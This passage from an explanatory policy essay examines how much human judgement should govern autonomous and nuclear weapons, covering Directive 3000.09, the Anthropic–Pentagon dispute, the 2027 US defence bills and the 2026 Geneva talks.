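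An army can therefore accept the argument from speed for missile defence without accepting it everywhere. If an enemy's autonomous drones began to win battles because they attacked sooner, waiting would become riskier and the army might have to change its mind about that mission. But it should ask for evidence that waiting for a human decision had caused its defeat. CNAS argues that bureaucracy and slow procurement hold back the American armed forces' use of AI, not rules or ethical worries. If so, removing people from decisions would do little to help them catch up.

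### Nuclear launch

An error with nuclear weapons could do enormous harm. If an error in an unforeseen case mattered a million times as much as an ordinary one, and waiting still lost 5 points, the machine would do better only if fewer than about one case in 3 million were unforeseen. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so there are no records of a real attack to learn from, and almost any serious alert would be unforeseen.

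The argument from speed does apply to nuclear weapons. A missile launched from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and leaders may have only a few minutes to decide whether to fire their own missiles before the attack destroys them. But a country with missile submarines at sea can absorb an attack and still retaliate, so it gains little by deciding faster. A country with a few vulnerable launchers has a stronger motive to automate, and automation would make its false alarms more dangerous to everyone. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed its leaders, but by most accounts it left the launch to officers in a bunker.

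A system that launched whenever its sensors reported an attack could have started a nuclear war at each of the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. People compared the satellite warning with the radar and did not launch. A better machine would have made the same comparison, which is a good reason to give officers one, provided that it can delay a launch but not order one.

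## What rules and proposals require of human judgement

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a weapon to make fewer mistakes than a soldier. It also doesn't ban autonomous weapons, although the Congressional Research Service notes that a number of news reports have said it does.

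### Directive 3000.09

American officials wanted "appropriate" to be flexible. In a 2018 paper they explained that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. People can also exercise judgement without controlling the weapon. Someone must decide how, when, where and why to use it, and must determine that the use will be lawful, but nobody has to approve each target. An officer who studies a stretch of sea and then launches a weapon to hunt warships there may have exercised all the judgement the directive requires.

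That is enough only if the officer can roughly foresee what the weapon will meet, so the directive depends more on people's foresight before launch than on their ability to notice surprises afterwards. But the Department of Defense lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, along with jamming, decoys and human error. The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It distinguishes this from the lowest possible risk, which an army could achieve by never attacking. It gives no figure for an acceptable level.

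Testers have to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures. They must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it goes wrong, and the armed forces must watch for changes in its surroundings and data after it enters service. These requirements are sensible and allow for situations the machine can't handle, but they assume that testers can imitate a clever enemy and that engineers can correct a fault before it does much harm.

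The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials reviewed. The directive doesn't specify whether retraining a recogniser on last week's video counts as a substantial difference, so an army that retrains often could either send the reviewers more requests than they can handle or skip review.

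Some weapons can skip the senior review but not the testing. They include supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. This exemption fits the evidence on speed, but it relies on supervisors being able to stop mistakes. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 would probably have qualified. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need", which is likely to arise often in a war. Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

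Weapons that attack only what an operator has selected are also exempt from the review. The operator can select a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, but not a whole class of target, such as every tank of a certain model. Tan describes a case that falls between the two. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones may hunt for them one at a time, unreviewed weapons are choosing targets in a situation that the commander did not assess.

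### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. The law requires the defence secretary to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, so the committees should learn of a new version even if it stays secret.

The order also requires an annual review, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* identifies as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Annual review makes sense if machines are improving quickly, but it may still be too slow. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new technology could make a policy out of date within six months.

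It is hard to predict whether the revision will make the rules stricter or looser. In an order, the White House says it wants military AI to be robust, meaning that it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A test of such robustness would be directly relevant to unforeseen situations. But in the same order, the White House tells officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and they could see a long test against secret surprises as one of those barriers. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth with concerns that a hurried update might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

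Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon before publishing his study of automation bias, is less worried because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. Soldiers have good reason to reject a weapon that might attack them, but less reason to reject one whose mistakes harm civilians far from their own positions, and their commanders may never learn of those mistakes.

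### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and supplied the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $200 million, had already argued that the technology was not ready. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that, without proper oversight, these weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. But he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to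 the defence of democracy, and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. According to Amodei, Anthropic offered to help make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

Amodei's position assumes that trained soldiers are better than current models at something important, and that this could change. The test results give some support to the first assumption, since very capable models can still overlook anomalies that most people would see. However, no public test has compared a leading model with soldiers choosing targets, and Amodei named no test or score that would change his mind. His judgement also applied to the models available in February, and Anthropic has released much stronger ones since. It has little bearing on the small recognisers that drones carry.

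The Pentagon's demand was about who should decide, not how reliable the models were. Its officials feared that a supplier might try to restrict its software if it disliked an operation. This fear is reasonable, because a commander can't rely on a tool that might be withdrawn. But "any lawful use" is a loose standard for weapons when neither American law nor the directive forbids fully autonomous ones. It leaves the military's reviewers to find out whether a model is good enough, although the company that trained it may know its weaknesses better.

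The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to label the company a supply chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic went to court on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April an appeals court refused Anthropic's request for a stay, which according to the report undid the injunction. The government therefore had the advantage as of 21 April, though the courts had not finally decided whether its actions were legal.

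Trump's June order strengthened the Pentagon's position by requiring contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or prevent its use. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to limited waivers. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon, so all this may concern a use that does not exist yet.

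### A refusal for now and a permanent ban

Today, Anthropic's refusal and a treaty ban would have the same effect on a weapon that hunts people in a town, but their effects would differ if machines improved. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and strictly limiting the rest.

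| Position | Fully autonomous weapons today | If machines proved better than soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed after review and testing | Approval would be easier |
| Anthropic | Not with its models | It might supply models, given proper oversight |
| ICRC | Ban on targeting people, strict limits on other uses | The ban on targeting people would remain |

A temporary refusal can change with new evidence, but somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough. The limits of testing make that hard, and a company that could win a large contract by saying yes has an incentive to do so. A ban on targeting people doesn't require this decision because it doesn't depend on an error rate. Someone who accepts the argument from responsibility may think such a ban is justified even if better machines could save lives. Anyone whose only objection is that machines make mistakes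 should prefer a ban with a review date.

Countries can withdraw even from a permanent ban. In 2025, five countries that border Russia announced that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they thought they might need them.

### The defence bills for 2027

Congress could write its own standard into law through the annual defence bill. In May and June, five senators introduced bills on military AI, according to Just Security, and the Senate Armed Services Committee included much of this work in the draft it finished on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a text that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapon record the data and logic it used to select targets.

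The Senate draft would require more of supervisors than the directive does. It assumes that a person who can watch and intervene will catch at least some errors. The evidence supports this only if the person has time, training and an independent way to check. The draft could also be hard to apply to a drone that has lost its radio link, so Congress would need to clarify whether limits set before launch are enough in that case.

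Other parts of the draft would help the Pentagon learn how well people and machines perform. It would have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show how often supervisors stop mistakes and how often they miss them. It would also have to study whether using AI erodes soldiers' essential skills. But the office that would check the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, which could leave too few testers for a strict testing rule to achieve much.

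The House committee's bill is less specific about weapons and leaves more to the Pentagon. *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the bill for failing to strengthen human oversight. But the current directive covers only weapons, not the software that recommends targets, and the House committee would extend the rules to AI used for operational planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, called this a "big change".

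This extension matters because some of the worst alleged failures, including Lavender and the strike in Minab, involved lists of targets rather than weapons that fired by themselves. The House approach takes into account that the weak point may be the reviewer's trust in a recommendation.

The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December, according to Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was not yet law then. It includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. Because final defence bills are compromises, the June drafts show what each committee wanted but are a poor guide to what will bind the Pentagon.

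### Five seconds to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation has also proposed that Congress require giving people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to defences that have to react immediately. The group argues that an operator with less time can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice. It also wants humans to normally select the targets, with full autonomy as an exception for particular missions.

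The group makes a good case that supervision is most likely to fail where autonomy is most useful, such as under jamming. But the proposed minimum of five seconds is very short. An operator who spent that long on each target could approve 720 an hour. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado and the officer who described his work with Lavender both took several times the minimum, and still lacked either the means or the inclination to check properly.

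Much would depend on what happened if the operator did nothing. If the weapon fired after five seconds unless someone objected, a distracted or trusting operator would let every error through. A weapon that needed approval to fire would at least hold fire while the operator was distracted. A single fixed review time also suits some missions badly. It might be long enough to notice children beside a lorry, but not to find out whether a building on a target list has become a school. For planned attacks, the Minab case suggests that requiring someone to look at a recent picture would do more good than requiring a set number of seconds for review.

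The group's other main proposal addresses this weakness better. Before winning a contract, a supplier would have to document what data it trained the system on, how the system is known to fail and what it is suitable for. An operator who knows that a recogniser's training data included no images of snow has a specific reason to doubt it in winter.

### A command for autonomous warfare

While Congress debates limits, the Pentagon is reorganising itself to use many more drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth wants the new command to link buying more closely with fighting, so that troops and engineers can adapt equipment quickly. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. Vincent adds that the command needs legislation, but an internal memo of 30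 November says that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

The command's name overstates what anyone has decided. Its approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and a drone with no one aboard may still have a pilot on the ground. But the mission statement emphasises numbers, cost and adaptation, which all encourage armies to give each operator more machines to watch. The plan also includes new military careers in robotics, which could produce the specialist operators Kania recommends, provided their training covers when to distrust a machine as well as how to use one.

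### The Geneva talks

An American rule can't bind other countries, and the main talks on an international rule have moved slowly. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

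States at a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026 failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that they instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The states will decide whether it should be legally binding only once the draft is finished.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. It has argued since 2018 that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians, so it sees a ban as a possible obstacle to safer weapons. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. Russia's position depends on commanders being able to apply the present rules to a machine whose behaviour they may be unable to predict.

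Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. Most participating governments held that the drafters of the laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, Julien Thöni, defended it as a "significant step forward".

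An agreed task and a deadline are progress after more than ten years of talks, but the same governments can block a binding text in 2028. Supporters of a binding treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get a stronger treaty, but without the United States and Russia, which refused to join either agreement. Meanwhile, weapons the talks are supposed to regulate are already in use in Ukraine.

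### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have agreed more easily about nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The Senate committee's draft would go further and prohibit, in American law, the use of AI to make any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

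Biden and Xi's agreement can suit both countries even if neither believes that people judge better than machines, because each has reason to fear an accidental launch by the other and neither gains much from letting a computer decide. But the agreement is a political statement with no inspections or legal force, and Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than China, is not a party to it.

It also covers only the final decision. A president could satisfy it while relying on AI to interpret the radar, estimate the size of the attack and recommend a response. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the Senate committee left it out. Keeping a person in charge of the launch would offer more protection if a source that doesn't share the machine's software or sensors also had to confirm the warning.
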